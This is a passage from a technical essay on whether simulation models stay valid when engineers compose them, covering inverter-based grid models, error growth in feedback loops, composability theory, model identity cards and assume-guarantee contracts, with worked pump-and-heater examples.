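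Planners often represent such plants with generic models from a standard library, which describe voltages and currents with phasors and treat the three phases of the grid as balanced. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* (2024) considers these models sufficient for building a simulation of an entire interconnected grid. For local studies, it advises against versions that the equipment manufacturer has not verified, because they do not represent the actual controls and protections accurately enough. The default parameters are only a starting point that helps the simulation to initialise, so users have to replace them with the settings of the particular plant.

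The models became unsuitable when engineers used them to predict whether a particular plant would stay connected after a nearby fault, rather than how a whole grid behaves. That outcome can depend on details that a generic model omits. For example, some inverters briefly stop supplying current when the voltage is abnormal, which engineers call momentary cessation. NERC's *Industry Webinar* lists modelling plants with these inverters using the library block reec_b instead of reec_a as a common mistake.

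Sometimes even the right library block is not enough. An inverter's protection may react to a sudden jump in the phase of the voltage within a fraction of a cycle, and a cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds at 60 hertz. Phasor models, like Modelica's quasi-static components, cannot represent changes this fast. In a presentation on the disturbances, NERC listed as one of their characteristics that phasor models could not recreate them.

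A generic model can run normally and produce a plausible curve even if it represents the plant badly, so planners may get no warning. They also lacked reliable data to compare it with. NERC checked the data for 150 plants and found many differences between the settings that owners reported from the field and those in the models:

| Setting | Match with the owner's model file | Match with the grid-wide model |
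|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of the response to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
| Threshold for responding to low frequency | 42% | 35% |

Many owners did not have the requested data readily available, so some of the mismatches may come from mistakes in the replies rather than in the models.

NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (May 2025) warned that planning studies had not predicted the major disturbances, and that NERC's studies could not reproduce them afterwards. The alert urges planners to request comparisons between models and measured responses. It also asks owners to watch for firmware updates that reset a plant's controls to factory defaults, because the model would then no longer match the plant.

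Owners and planners had to reply to the alert, but they face no penalty if they don't follow its advice. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had already ordered NERC to submit standards covering model validation by 4 November 2025, according to the Federal Register (2026). The standards were still under review in February 2026, according to the *IBRWG Update* (2026) from ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas. ERCOT has its own stricter rule. It no longer allows generic models of plant controllers based on standard library blocks, according to ESIG's *September 23 2025 Meeting Recap* (2025).

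According to a report that ERCOT summarised in April 2026, four disturbances in western North America in 2024 resulted from the plants' settings and not from fundamental limits of the equipment. The models did not disconnect any plants themselves, but a better model might have let planners find the harmful settings in advance. NERC's evidence combines two problems, wrong parameters in a suitable model and the use of an unsuitable model, and does not show how much each contributed. Only the second clearly involves the limits of the model itself.

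### Would a range check have helped?

A range check would have helped most with the filter. Once the team had measured the resistor's limits, the search could have compared them with the current and frequency in each design and rejected designs that fell outside them. The check would not have caught a similar problem in the capacitor or inductor, because nobody had measured their ranges.

A check on Crater's inputs would also have given a warning, since the foam's diameter was three times the upper limit. But the engineer who ran the program already had doubts about the foam's size. The team also needed to recognise that Crater's record of overestimating damage applied only to small debris, which a warning about the diameter might not have shown them.

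Before the Ariane 5 flight, engineers could have compared the largest expected horizontal bias with the limit of 32,767. They would have had to know that the limit existed and calculate the bias for the new trajectory. The developers who left the variable unprotected knew about the risk, but later reviewers had no easy way to find it.

In the power grids, software could compare a model's parameters with the plant's settings if the owner has recorded those settings accurately. Software could not detect that a phasor model omits a fast protection function, because the model has no variable for that function. Someone who knows how the inverter works has to notice the omission and choose a more detailed model.

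## Is a system model valid if all its components are?

A system model can be wrong even if every component in it is valid. An engineer who tests a component on a bench chooses its inputs and surroundings, but in a system model the other components determine them and may push the component out of its validity range or magnify its small errors. All the components may also omit the same effect.

### When one component drives another out of range

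Suppose an engineer connects an amplifier to a resistor. The amplifier model multiplies its input voltage by 10 and is valid for inputs up to 8 volts. The resistor model is valid up to 48.1 volts, the limit that Van Mierlo and colleagues measured at 50 °C. An input of 6 volts suits the amplifier model, but the resulting 60 volts are too much for the resistor model. The evidence for the two components therefore covers the pair only up to 4.81 volts. If V_A and V_B are the two validity ranges and A(u) is the first component's output for the input u, the inputs covered are:

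```
V_AB = { u in V_A : A(u) in V_B }
```

The automated search that designed the high-pass filter had no such condition.

When a component stores energy, a limit on the present input is not enough. Take a resistor model that is valid up to 144 °C. At full power, the resistor would eventually warm from 20 to 220 °C, with a time constant of 10 minutes (the time it takes to cover 63% of the remaining difference). The circuit sends it identical five-minute pulses of full power, with two-minute pauses between them:

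| Pulse | Temperature at the end of the pulse |
|---|---|
| First | 99 °C |
| Second | 138 °C |
| Third | 157 °C |

The third pulse is no stronger or longer than the first, but it takes the model out of its range. The system model's validity depends on its trajectory, meaning how its variables change over the whole run. Falkenhainer and Forbus (1991) let modellers restrict the trajectory through "operating assumptions", for example that the system is in a steady state, which would rule out the pulses.

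The falling-ball contest produced both kinds of condition. Spiegel and colleagues sorted the 29 entries on the pooled list into three groups. Nineteen concern things that stay fixed, such as the smoothness of the ball, so a user can check them once at the start. Three depend on the ball's speed, which must stay well below the speeds of sound and light and keep the Reynolds number between 0.01 and 10 million. A user must recheck these whenever the speed changes. The other seven concern relations between objects.

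A cannon shell violates conditions from the first two groups. At 800 metres per second it is supersonic, so its drag no longer depends on the Reynolds number alone. It also climbs into thinner air, but the model assumes constant density. In the First World War, gunners found that shells went further when aimed above the angle previously believed to be best, because the thin air slowed them less.

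A range check during a simulation is only as accurate as the simulated trajectory. If the simulation gives 47.5 volts with an error of up to 2%, the real voltage may be as high as 48.45 volts, which is over the limit. Once a component has left its range, later results are doubtful even if its variables return to permitted values, because the simulation continues from a state that may be wrong.

### Small errors in a feedback loop

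Errors can build up in a chain of components. If ten components in series each have 2% more gain in reality than in the model, the real output is 22% higher than the prediction. Errors can grow much more in a loop, because they act again on every pass.

Consider a power transistor on a heat sink. As the transistor warms up, more current leaks through it and it gives off more heat. In the model, each degree adds 0.09 watts of heat, and each extra watt makes the transistor 10 degrees hotter. The product of these two gains, 0.9, is the loop gain L. If the room warms by 1 degree, so does the transistor. The extra heat then adds another 0.9 degrees, the heat from those adds 0.81, and so on:

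```
1 + L + L² + L³ + ...  =  1 / (1 − L)  =  1 / (1 − 0.9)  =  10
```

The model therefore predicts a rise of 10 degrees. The real rise is larger if both components have slightly more gain than their models:

| Extra gain in each real component | Loop gain | Rise in temperature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 10 degrees |
| 1% | 0.918 | 12.2 degrees |
| 2% | 0.936 | 15.7 degrees |
| 5% | 0.992 | About 129 degrees |
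| 6% | 1.011 | No limit |

A user who tolerates a 5% error in each gain would accept both component models in the fourth row, even though the real temperature rise is 13 times the prediction. In the last row, the model is stable but the real loop is unstable, so each pass adds more heat than the one before, and the temperature climbs until the transistor fails or some effect outside the model stops it.

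The formula 1/(1 − L) applies only when L is below 1. For a loop gain of 1.011 it gives about −89. A program that solves only for the steady state would return this number, implying that warming the room by 1 degree cools the transistor by 89 degrees. An engineer would notice this absurd result here, but might not in a large model where the loop affects only a minor variable. A simulation over time would show the temperature running away if the component models had the correct gains.

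Negative feedback, in which the loop opposes a change, can reduce errors. Suppose an amplifier has a gain of 1,000, and a second component subtracts a tenth of the output from the input. The gain of the whole circuit is then about 9.9. If the amplifier's real gain is 10% higher than in the model, the circuit's gain changes by only 0.1%. But if the fraction subtracted is 10% higher than in the model (0.11 instead of 0.1), the circuit's gain falls by 9%. A 10% tolerance is therefore unnecessarily strict for the amplifier and perhaps too loose for the second component, and the author of a library component can't know which role it will have.

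The system as a whole can also amplify errors. Petty's *Modeling and Validation Challenges for Complex Systems* lists sensitivity to initial conditions as a defining characteristic of complex systems. If an error doubles every second, an initial error of 0.1% exceeds 100% after ten seconds, however accurate the component models are. The system model may still predict a long-term average well, so its validity depends on the property of interest.

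### Idealizations that do not fit together

Some idealizations work separately but contradict each other when combined. An ideal battery keeps its voltage constant whatever current flows, which is a good approximation under a light load. If an engineer connects an ideal 12-volt battery in parallel with an ideal 12.1-volt one, the equations require one voltage to have two values, so they have no solution and the software reports an error. Real batteries have internal resistance, and if each had 0.01 ohms, a current of 5 amperes would flow between them.

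An effect that both component models leave out is harder to find because the equations can still have a solution. Suppose a power converter sits on a metal plate and gives off 50 watts of heat. The converter model's author fixes the converter's temperature at 20 °C, expecting the plate to carry the heat away. The plate model's author leaves out heat from the converter, expecting the converter to have its own fan. Both models may have passed their tests, the first with a well-cooled plate and the second with a fan-cooled converter.

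In the system model, the 50 watts disappear. Over an hour they amount to 180 kilojoules, enough to heat a 2-kilogram aluminium plate by about 100 degrees if none of the heat escapes. An assertion on either temperature would pass, because neither simulated temperature rises.

The seven remaining conditions in the falling-ball study are of this type. One is that the ball doesn't transfer heat to the fluid. Another is that the ball, the fluid and the Earth interact with nothing else, which stops being true as soon as someone connects the model to another. Spiegel and colleagues explain that modellers must then specify how every pair of object types interacts. Three types make 3 pairs, but 50 types make 1,225. Modellers can save work by leaving a pair blank to mean "no interaction". They warn that this convention can cause trouble when people combine several components and unintentionally leave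 new pairs unspecified. A missing line on a Modelica diagram is ambiguous in the same way, since it may mean that an effect is negligible or that nobody thought of it.

Components can also exchange a number that each defines differently. Davis (2006), in *Composability*, an appendix to a National Research Council report on military simulation, gives the example of "temperature", which may refer to a surface, the surrounding air or an average along a path through the ocean. The two resistor studies also used the word in different senses. A connector that specifies only the unit would accept any of these temperatures. Davis adds that the components' assumptions may be consistent but wrong. For example, every component in a cabinet may assume air at 20 °C when the real air is at 45 °C.

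### What composability theory says

In *Models, Composability, and Validity*, Weisel (2004) distinguishes syntactic composability, which is whether engineers can connect a set of components, from semantic composability, which is whether the combination is meaningful. Modelica tools test much of syntactic composability by checking that connectors match.

Weisel and Mikel Petty developed a formal theory of the second question. Mahmood (2013), in *A Verification Framework for Component Based Modeling and Simulation*, sets out its main definitions:

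| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Model | A computable function y = f(x), meaning a finite procedure that gives exactly one output for each input |
| Simulation | Repeated execution of the model, in which each step passes its results to the next |
| Composition | h(x) = f(g(x)), so that the output of one model is the input of another |
| Perfect model | A model that represents perfect observations of the real system |
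| Valid model | A model whose simulation is close to that of the perfect model |

In *Theory and Practice for Simulation Interconnection*, Page (2007) describes models as computable functions whose inputs and outputs are lists of whole numbers. Composing two computable functions always gives another computable function, so a computer can run the combined model. But the combined model may be invalid even if both components are valid. Page gives an example, considered by Petty, Weisel and Mielke, in which two models each satisfy an objective but their combination does not.

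A small example with a tolerance of 1 shows how this can happen. An asterisk marks the perfect models:

```
g*(x) = x            g(x) = x + 1        wrong by 1, so valid
f*(x) = 1000 * x     f(x) = 1000 * x     exact, so valid

f*(g*(x)) = 1000 * x
f(g(x))   = 1000 * x + 1000              wrong by 1000, so invalid
```

The example proves that validity within a nonzero tolerance does not by itself guarantee a valid composition. It doesn't show that compositions are usually invalid, or that nobody can establish the validity of a particular one. With more information about the components, an engineer can limit the error. Let g be accurate to within ε_g for the input x, and f to within ε_f throughout its validity range. Then:

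```
| f(g(x)) − f*(g*(x)) |  ≤  ε_f + K * ε_g
```

This inequality holds under three conditions:

- The value g(x) lies in the validity range of f.
- The real second part magnifies a difference between two inputs by a factor of at most K.
- The real parts affect each other only through the connection in the model, so that f*(g*(x)) correctly describes the real system.

The amplifier and resistor violated the first condition at 6 volts. K is 1,000 in the numerical example, so the inequality allows an error of 1,000. The converter and plate violated the third condition because the real converter heats the plate through a path that the model omits.

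The same reasoning applies to a loop. If each pass adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most K, the total error stays below ε/(1 − K) as long as K is less than 1. For K = 0.9, that is 10ε. If K is 1 or more, the calculated bound grows with every pass, although the actual error may stay small.

People sometimes overstate the negative result. In a mailing-list exchange, one modeller recalled a proof by Petty that nothing can be asserted about the validity of two valid models in combination. Waites (2021), in *Credibility “for EACH USE”*, answered that this is very likely true in general but that some special cases allow more. One example is a system of differential equations whose rate of change is the sum of two models, A and B. Software can advance A and B separately in time steps of length h with an error of order h relative to the joint solution, so halving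 the step roughly halves the error. This guarantee covers only the numerical error from separating A and B, and an engineer still has to find out whether their sum describes the real system.

The theory's definition of validity is as hard to apply as the earlier formula for the validity range, because nobody has the perfect model.

Computing time also limits automated design. Page reports a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a collection of components contains a combination that meets given objectives, even when descriptions of the components are enough to judge each combination. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. A library of 50 components has about 10¹⁵ possible subsets, too many for a program to try. This limit matters less to an engineer who already has a design and wants to know whether its model is valid.

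### The same problem in software

Programmers who build large programs from existing parts have had similar problems. Spiegel and colleagues recount how David Garlan, Robert Allen and John Ockerbloom (1995) tried to assemble a programming environment from existing subsystems. They encountered what they called architectural mismatches, which are incorrect assumptions built into a component about the environment where it will operate. For instance, two packages may each contain a main loop meant to control the whole program. The undocumented assumptions made the project very difficult, but Garlan and colleagues described the original programmers as neither lazy, stupid nor malicious.

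Kevin Sullivan and John Knight (1996) had a much better experience, which Spiegel and colleagues also describe. In about one person-week, they built a fault analysis tool containing several million lines of code, of which only about 10,000 were specific to the tool. They concluded that components are easy to compose only if they are designed for it. Their components followed a common set of requirements. Spiegel and colleagues suggest that a model library could similarly state the limits that apply to all its components, for example that none of them covers relativistic effects.

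A shared standard makes components easier to connect, but it can't ensure that the physics of the combined model is right. The resistors, pipes and motors in the Modelica Standard Library follow common rules, and an engineer can still combine them into a model that omits 50 watts of heat.

### When composition works

Engineers routinely assemble useful models from components, so the problems above can't usually make such models useless. Page similarly argues that linked military simulations have succeeded too often for the technology to be condemned. Armed forces have linked independently developed simulations for decades, including in major annual exercises. Page also calls linked simulations expensive, difficult to use and fragile. A training exercise can succeed even if the simulated outcome of a battle is inaccurate, so this record is weaker evidence that assembled models can predict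 how a machine will behave.

Composition often works partly because many components influence each other only weakly. For example, an engineer might model a voltage source with an internal resistance of 100 ohms as ideal. If the source feeds a sensor with a resistance of 100,000 ohms, the error in the voltage is about 0.1%. If the same source feeds a 100-ohm load, the model gives twice the real voltage, so the idealization is suitable only for the first circuit.

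Loops also cause less trouble when they are far from instability. For small errors, the relative error in 1/(1 − L), where L is the loop gain, is about L/(1 − L) times the relative error in L. This factor is 9 for a loop gain of 0.9 and about 0.4 for a gain of 0.3. If both components have 2% more gain than their models, the result changes by 57% in the first case and by less than 2% in the second. An engineer can estimate this sensitivity by varying the gains within their tolerances and rerunning the simulation.

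Some systems limit the error where components connect. In SIMNET, a network of military vehicle simulators that began in 1983, each simulator estimated the positions of the other vehicles between messages by extending their last reported movements. The simulator responsible for a vehicle made the same estimate, compared it with the vehicle's exact position in the simulation, and sent an update when the difference exceeded an agreed threshold. Component models of a real machine can't correct each other this way, because none of them contains the machine's true state.

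Conservation laws at the connectors help prevent omissions. In Modelica, the heat flows at a connection must add up to zero, so heat that leaves one component has to enter another. If the converter and the plate both had heat ports and the engineer connected them, the 50 watts would reach the plate. If a port is missing or turned off, as the Resistor's is by default, the heat leaves the model. The engineer can look for such losses by comparing the energy that enters the model with the energy that leaves it or remains stored. An unexplained difference of 50 watts would point to the missing path. This check can't detect heat that no component calculates or heat that takes the wrong path.

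Contracts can state range conditions between components, but engineers also need to test the assembled system. *Towards Semantic Model Composition via Experiments* describes software that partly automates such tests and demonstrates it on Lotka-Volterra models, which describe how the numbers of predators and prey affect each other. A modeller records the properties of each component's behaviour and the conditions under which they hold, and the software generates experiments to test whether the properties still hold in the combined model. For example, the property "the prey never die out" might hold in a model with one predator but fail when a modeller adds a second.

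Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can express such properties precisely. Uhrmacher and colleagues describe operators for conditions that must hold always, eventually or until some other event. For the pulsed resistor, a property could be that the temperature always stays below 144 °C. The choice of experiment still matters, because a simulation that ends after two pulses would confirm this property and one that includes the third would refute it. For the converter and plate, a simulation of any length would pass a similar test because the model omits the heat, so an engineer would have to run the real converter on the plate and measure the temperature.

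## Can assumptions be checked before a simulation runs?

Testing a real converter on its plate is slow, but some mismatches can be found much earlier. Before anyone simulated or built the high-pass filter, a program could have detected that its voltage was too high for its resistor model, but only if both limits had been machine-readable.

The simplest way to document a model's assumptions is to attach a description to the model. With more effort, model authors can list the assumptions so that a program can choose between models, or write them as formulas that a program can combine.

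### Identity cards for models

A model identity card is a form with standard fields that accompanies a model. IRT SystemX and prostep ivip's *MIC Core specification* defines 19 fields that different metadata standards can share. They include these:

| Subject | Examples of fields | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Name, release, supplier, confidentiality level | Mandatory |
| Purpose | What the author built or validated the model for | Recommended |
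| Assumptions | Modelling choices, limitations | Recommended |
| Evidence | Validation status, procedure, report | Recommended |

The four administrative fields in the first row are the only mandatory ones, so a card can be complete without a single assumption.

The limitations are also free text. One sample entry restricts a model to temperatures between 0 and 50 degrees. An engineer can probably guess what this means, but a program can't determine whether the limit applies to the air or the component, or which temperature scale it uses.

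The specification comes with an automatic check for cards in XML. The check tests whether the release date has the right format and whether the confidentiality level is one of four permitted values. For the limitations, it tests only whether an entry exists. If there is none, the software can offer a quick fix that inserts an entry containing only the word "Limitation", and the card then passes.

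Cards still help people who search a company's model database or order a model from a supplier. In *Multidisciplinary Simulation Model Development*, Sirin describes a manufacturer that includes an identity card in its request for a model, so both companies can find mismatched interfaces before they integrate the models. Renault introduced cards to manage thousands of simulation models, but managing them remains difficult, according to *Model management at the Renault virtual simulation team* (Blouin, Pautet and colleagues, 2024).

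Validity depends on what the user wants to know as well as on the model, so a card for the model contains only part of the information needed to check it. IRT SystemX and prostep ivip's *SIC Core specification*, a draft that is not yet binding, adds a card for the simulation task. This card's mandatory fields include the engineering question and a quality criterion, which correspond roughly to the property of interest and the tolerance. These fields are also free text, so a person has to compare the two cards.

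### Records for each parameter

Otter, Reiner and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Modelica Models with Credibility Information*, proposed adding information to each parameter of a Modelica model. Their free library stores a parameter's value together with three kinds of information:

- Traceability information tells the user where the value came from.
- Uncertainty information gives a nominal value and the lowest and highest possible values, sometimes with a probability distribution.
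- Calibration information describes how somebody fitted the value to data.

According to OpenModelica's *Traceability information*, the source of a value can be unknown, estimated, provided (for example by a data sheet), computed, measured or calibrated. If the Resistor's default temperature coefficient of zero were labelled "unknown", a program could find every resistor in a circuit that still used this default.

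Simulation tools can also use the uncertainty information to run a model many times with different values. The records remain available when an engineer exports the model as an FMU. But Otter, Reiner and Tobolar acknowledge in *Package Credibility* that users still have to copy some data by hand for calibration and these repeated runs.

The records describe the parameters but contain little about the equations. An engineer may accurately document that a resistor has a resistance of 99 to 101 ohms at room temperature, but the constant-resistance model will still be wrong at 180 °C.

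### Letting a program choose the models

Falkenhainer and Forbus (1991), in *Compositional modeling*, went further and let a program select models by their assumptions. They built it to answer students' questions about a ship's steam engine. Its library consists of small *model fragments*, each with four parts:

| Part | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The objects and how they are connected | Two containers joined by a pipe |
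| A | Simplifications and point of view | The fluid flows without friction |
| O | Operating conditions | The pressure is higher in the first container |
| R | The resulting relations | An equation for the flow |

The equations in R apply only if I, A and O all hold:

```
I and A and O  →  R
```

Some assumptions exclude each other. A model of a flow can treat the fluid as having no viscosity, ordinary viscosity or the more complicated viscosity of toothpaste, but only one of these. Falkenhainer and Forbus group such alternatives into *assumption classes*, ordered from the simplest to the most complex. When a class is relevant, the program must choose exactly one member.

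Suppose a student asks how the furnace's ratio of fuel to air affects the amount of steam in the superheater, which heats the steam further after it leaves the boiler. The program first matches all the fragments in its library to the objects in the steam plant. It then takes four steps:

1. It finds the fragments that define the quantities in the question and collects their assumptions. These require a furnace, a superheater and a description of fluids in containers.
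2. It adds any objects that the question leaves out but the answer needs. The smallest subsystem that contains both the furnace and the superheater also contains the boiler, so the program adds the boiler. It leaves out the turbine and the condenser.
3. It finds the choices that remain open. For each of the three objects it must decide whether to include geometry and whether to include thermal properties, and for each of three flows whether to include viscosity. These nine choices allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations.
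4. It prefers the combinations with the fewest objects and, among those, the one with the simplest options. Here it leaves out geometry, thermal properties and viscosity.

A truth maintenance system is a bookkeeping program that records which assumptions each statement depends on. This lets it reject contradictory assumptions, such as that a flow is both turbulent and frictionless.

The selection makes the model much smaller. A complete model of the plant has 83 fragments and 89 quantities. When asked what affects the plant's efficiency, the program used 7 fragments and 8 quantities.

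Some operating conditions can't be checked before a simulation runs because they depend on its results. In another example, oil flows between three containers through two pipes. The flow speed isn't known in advance, so the program starts with a model of smooth, laminar flow in both pipes, which is valid up to a Reynolds number of about 2,300. In the simulation, the Reynolds number reaches 54,000 in one pipe and never exceeds 1,100 in the other. The program then replaces the laminar model in the first pipe with a turbulent one and runs the simulation again.

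Like an assertion, this correction works only if the model calculates the quantity that has a limit. One fragment in the library limits a liquid's temperature to its boiling point, but it applies only when the model includes thermal properties. For the question about the superheater, the program left out thermal properties, so the selected model lacked this limit.

Falkenhainer and Forbus also assume that someone already knows when each approximation is valid. They concede that for many approximations nobody does, and that the known limits are rules of thumb based on a typical error of about 5%. A user who can tolerate only 1% error would need different limits.

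Computing time is a problem here, as it is in the search for suitable combinations of components. Nayak and Joskowicz (1996), in *Efficient compositional modeling for generating causal explanations*, report that selecting a model is intractable in general. It becomes tractable if all the approximations, roughly speaking, only remove links between causes and effects.

### Contracts

The steam engine program chooses fragments whose assumptions don't contradict each other. A *contract* also shows which component is responsible for making an assumption true. It pairs what a component assumes about its environment with what it guarantees if the assumption holds. Contracts come from software engineering, where Bertrand Meyer used them to make programs more reliable. Biglari and colleagues credit Albert Benveniste and colleagues with extending them in 2007 to systems that combine software and physical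 parts.

Formally, a contract is a pair (A, G). Both are sets of possible runs, where a run gives the value of every variable over time. A contains the runs in which the environment behaves as assumed, and G those in which the component keeps its guarantee. A component with behaviour B satisfies the contract if every run in both A and B is also in G:

```
A ∩ B ⊆ G
```

If the assumption is false, the component may do anything. The *saturated* form of a contract makes this explicit by adding all runs outside A to the guarantee, so that G becomes G ∪ ¬A. For two saturated contracts, Braun and colleagues give this rule for the contract of the combined system:

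```
guarantee:    G1 ∩ G2
assumption:   (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2)
```

The system guarantees that it satisfies both contracts. Its assumption has two parts. The first requires everything that either component assumes, and the second removes the requirements that the components meet for each other.

### A pump, a heater and water

Suppose a pump sends water through a 10-kilowatt heater. An engineer describes the water with a model that is valid only for liquid. In these contracts, U is the pump's supply voltage, m the flow of water, T_in and T the temperatures before and after the heater, and p the absolute pressure:

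| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | U ≥ 220 V | m ≥ 0.05 kg/s |
| Heater | m ≥ 0.05 kg/s and T_in ≤ 40 °C | T ≤ 90 °C |
| Water model | T ≤ 95 °C and p ≥ 1 bar | Heat capacity correct to within 1% |

The heater's guarantee follows from the energy it adds. At the lowest permitted flow, 10,000 watts warm the water by 10,000 / (0.05 × 4,184), or about 48 degrees. Water that enters at 40 °C therefore leaves at about 88 °C, just below the 90 °C limit.

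In saturated form, the guarantees of the pump and the heater are:

```
G1:   m ≥ 0.05   or   U < 220
G2:   T ≤ 90     or   m < 0.05   or   T_in > 40
```

The first part of the combined assumption, A1 ∩ A2, contains the runs with U ≥ 220, T_in ≤ 40 and m ≥ 0.05, so on its own it would still require the user to check the flow. The second part adds every run in which a component breaks its contract. This includes any run with U ≥ 220 and m < 0.05, because the pump has enough voltage but delivers too little water. The combined assumption therefore includes all runs with U ≥ 220 and T_in ≤ 40, whatever the flow. Engineers say that the pump has *discharged* the condition on the flow.

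The second part also adds runs in which a component is broken. Working components never produce these runs, so the user can ignore them and check only U and T_in.

The water model is added in the same way. It assumes a temperature of at most 95 °C. The heater meets this assumption because it guarantees at most 90 °C, but no component guarantees the pressure.

| Assumption | Who makes sure that it holds? |
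|---|---|
| m ≥ 0.05 kg/s | Pump |
| T ≤ 95 °C | Heater |
| U ≥ 220 V | User |
| T_in ≤ 40 °C | User |
| p ≥ 1 bar | User |

The remaining condition on pressure matters because water boils at about 86 °C at 0.6 bar, so it could boil even when the pump and the heater both satisfy their contracts.

If the engineer chooses a cheaper pump guaranteed to deliver only 0.04 kilograms of water per second, a program can report the problem without a simulation, because the heater needs more. The report may be too cautious, since the pump may usually deliver more than that. But at 0.04 kilograms per second, the water would leave the heater at almost 100 °C.

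### When two components rely on each other

The calculation needs more care if the water flows in a closed loop. Hot water can form vapour bubbles in a pump and reduce its flow, so suppose the pump now assumes that the water is no hotter than 95 °C. The pump then relies on the heater for the temperature, and the heater relies on the pump for the flow. It's tempting to conclude that each discharges the other's assumption and nothing is left to check. With all other conditions met, the contracts allow more than that:

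| Flow | Temperature | Pump keeps its contract? | Heater keeps its contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.05 kg/s | At most 90 °C | Yes | Yes |
| At least 0.05 kg/s | Above 95 °C | Yes | No |
| Below 0.05 kg/s | At most 90 °C | No | Yes |
| Below 0.05 kg/s | Above 95 °C | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, both assumptions are false, so neither component has to keep its guarantee. The system can then be hot with almost no flow, even though neither component has broken its contract. This could happen if someone restarts the pump after a power cut while the heater is still hot.

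The composition formula correctly produces a combined assumption that excludes only the last row, so the user has to show that the system never enters that state. One way is to show that the loop starts cool with enough flow, and that neither quantity can cross its limit before the other component has time to respond.

### Choosing simulation models for automated driving

Contracts also help engineers choose between models of the same component. One contract *refines* another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A pump that needs only 200 volts and guarantees 0.06 kilograms per second can replace the original pump without anyone rechecking the rest of the system, but one that needs 200 volts and guarantees only 0.045 kilograms per second can't.

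Braun and colleagues apply this idea to tests of automated cars, where there are too many test cases for experts to assemble a suitable simulation for each by hand. In their proposal, each simulation model has a contract with its validity range as the assumption and a certain accuracy as the guarantee. Each test case also has a contract, with the traffic scenario's conditions as the assumption and the required accuracy as the guarantee.

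A program first checks that units and data types match and that no variable has more than one source. It then combines the contracts of the chosen models and tests whether the combined contract refines the contract of the test case. If it does, the simulation is valid enough for that test. If several combinations pass, the engineer can choose the one that needs the least computing time. For example, a simple two-wheel model of a car may replace a detailed one if it's accurate enough for the test.

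If no combination passes, an engineer can use an operation called the *quotient* to calculate what a missing model would have to assume and guarantee. In the pump example, an engineer with only the heater who wanted water at no more than 90 °C could find that the missing pump must deliver at least 0.05 kilograms per second.

As with the decision to change lanes, the required accuracy depends on how close the result is to a threshold. If a car must stay at least 1.5 metres from a pedestrian, an error of 0.2 metres can't change the verdict at a simulated distance of 1.8 metres, but it can at 1.6 metres. Braun and colleagues suggest a guarantee strict enough to make the verdict unambiguous, but leave open how to derive one that convinces the people who rely on the test.

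Their proposal is a concept that they have not tested on real models. They assume that the contracts of the individual models determine how the combined simulation behaves, but acknowledge that coupling can produce effects that no single contract describes. They also suggest checking the contracts during or after each run, because a contract may be incomplete or a model may not satisfy it.

### Tools and languages

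Software can do these calculations automatically when the conditions are simple enough. Pacti, an open-source tool, combines contracts written as linear inequalities, such as m ≥ 0.05. Linear inequalities can't express the heater's temperature rise exactly, because it is inversely proportional to the flow. The engineer has to replace the curve with fixed limits, which loses some precision.

Modelica has no built-in contracts. The table of contents in the Modelica Association's version 3.7 specification lists no section on contracts or assumptions. A model author can write a contract's assumption and guarantee as assertions, which the software tests during a run, but the language doesn't distinguish between them. A toolmaker could store contracts in vendor-specific annotations, though other tools would probably ignore them.

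SysML v2, a language for describing systems and their requirements, comes closer because a requirement can contain some constraints marked `assume` and others marked `require`. These record the two halves of a contract, but a separate program still has to combine contracts and find the assumptions that remain.

Modelica's connectors also make contracts harder to write. In the theory that Braun and colleagues use, exactly one component controls each variable, so it's clear which component must guarantee it. But a Modelica component has no fixed inputs and outputs. The flow through a real pump depends partly on the resistance of the heater's pipes, so the pump can't guarantee 0.05 kilograms per second on its own. Its contract would also need to assume a maximum pressure difference, and the heater would have to guarantee that the pressure difference across its pipes stays below that maximum.

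### From validity frames to contracts

A validity frame already contains much of the information needed for a contract. Biglari and colleagues propose using the frame's influencing factors and constraints as assumptions, and the model's possible outputs and their accuracy as guarantees. If an engineer uses the model to optimise a design, the optimisation software adds more assumptions, for example about the accuracy of its solver.

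Their example is the car suspension described earlier, now with three spring stiffnesses for different speeds. The paper gives the speeds in a table of contracts and again in a formula for the whole system, and the two don't match:

| Spring stiffness | Speeds in the contract | Speeds in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 N/m | Below 25 m/s | 0 to 30 m/s |
| 22,000 N/m | 25 to 40 m/s | 30 to 50 m/s |
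| 35,000 N/m | 40 to 70 m/s | 50 to 70 m/s |

At 30 metres per second, the formula selects the softest spring, although that spring's contract only covers speeds up to 25. The contract guarantees a smoothing score, a measure of how well the suspension absorbs a bump, of at least 0.65 with a margin of 0.05. In the paper's simulations, the score at 30 metres per second is only 0.58. The mismatch is probably a slip in the formula, since the table agrees with the simulation results. A program could find this kind of mistake by comparing the two sets of ranges.

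Biglari and colleagues have shown how parts of a validity frame correspond to parts of a contract, but they have not yet given a general method for translating one into the other. They name fully formalizing validity frames as contracts, including their composition, as their main future work. *Simulation validation using the compatibility between Simulation Model and Experimental Frame* instead describes the model and the experimental frame as automata, which are systems that move between defined states, and uses model checking to detect incompatibilities between the two.

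### Unnoticed assumptions, narrow contracts and too few authors

A program can't check an assumption that nobody has written down. For example, the three contracts for the pump, heater and water would pass every check despite frost or boiling. They don't mention frost, and they use T for the average temperature of the water leaving the heater. The water touching the heating element is hotter and may boil even if the average never exceeds 90 °C.

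Assumption classes offer only a partial remedy, because somebody still has to notice an effect first. Once one person has noticed that frost matters, a library can require the author of every fluid component to state whether the component covers freezing, so an omission shows up as a missing answer. In the falling-ball contest, different groups noticed different assumptions, which suggests that a shared list would grow as more specialists contributed.

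Authors can also make a contract so narrow that it's almost useless. For example, a manufacturer could truthfully guarantee the pump's flow only at exactly 230 volts, with clean water at 20 °C and a new filter, but the pump would rarely run under those conditions. In the extreme case, the assumption is impossible, such as a flow both above 0.05 and below 0.04, so every component satisfies the contract. A program can detect an impossible assumption, but judging whether a possible one is too narrow requires knowing how people will use the component.

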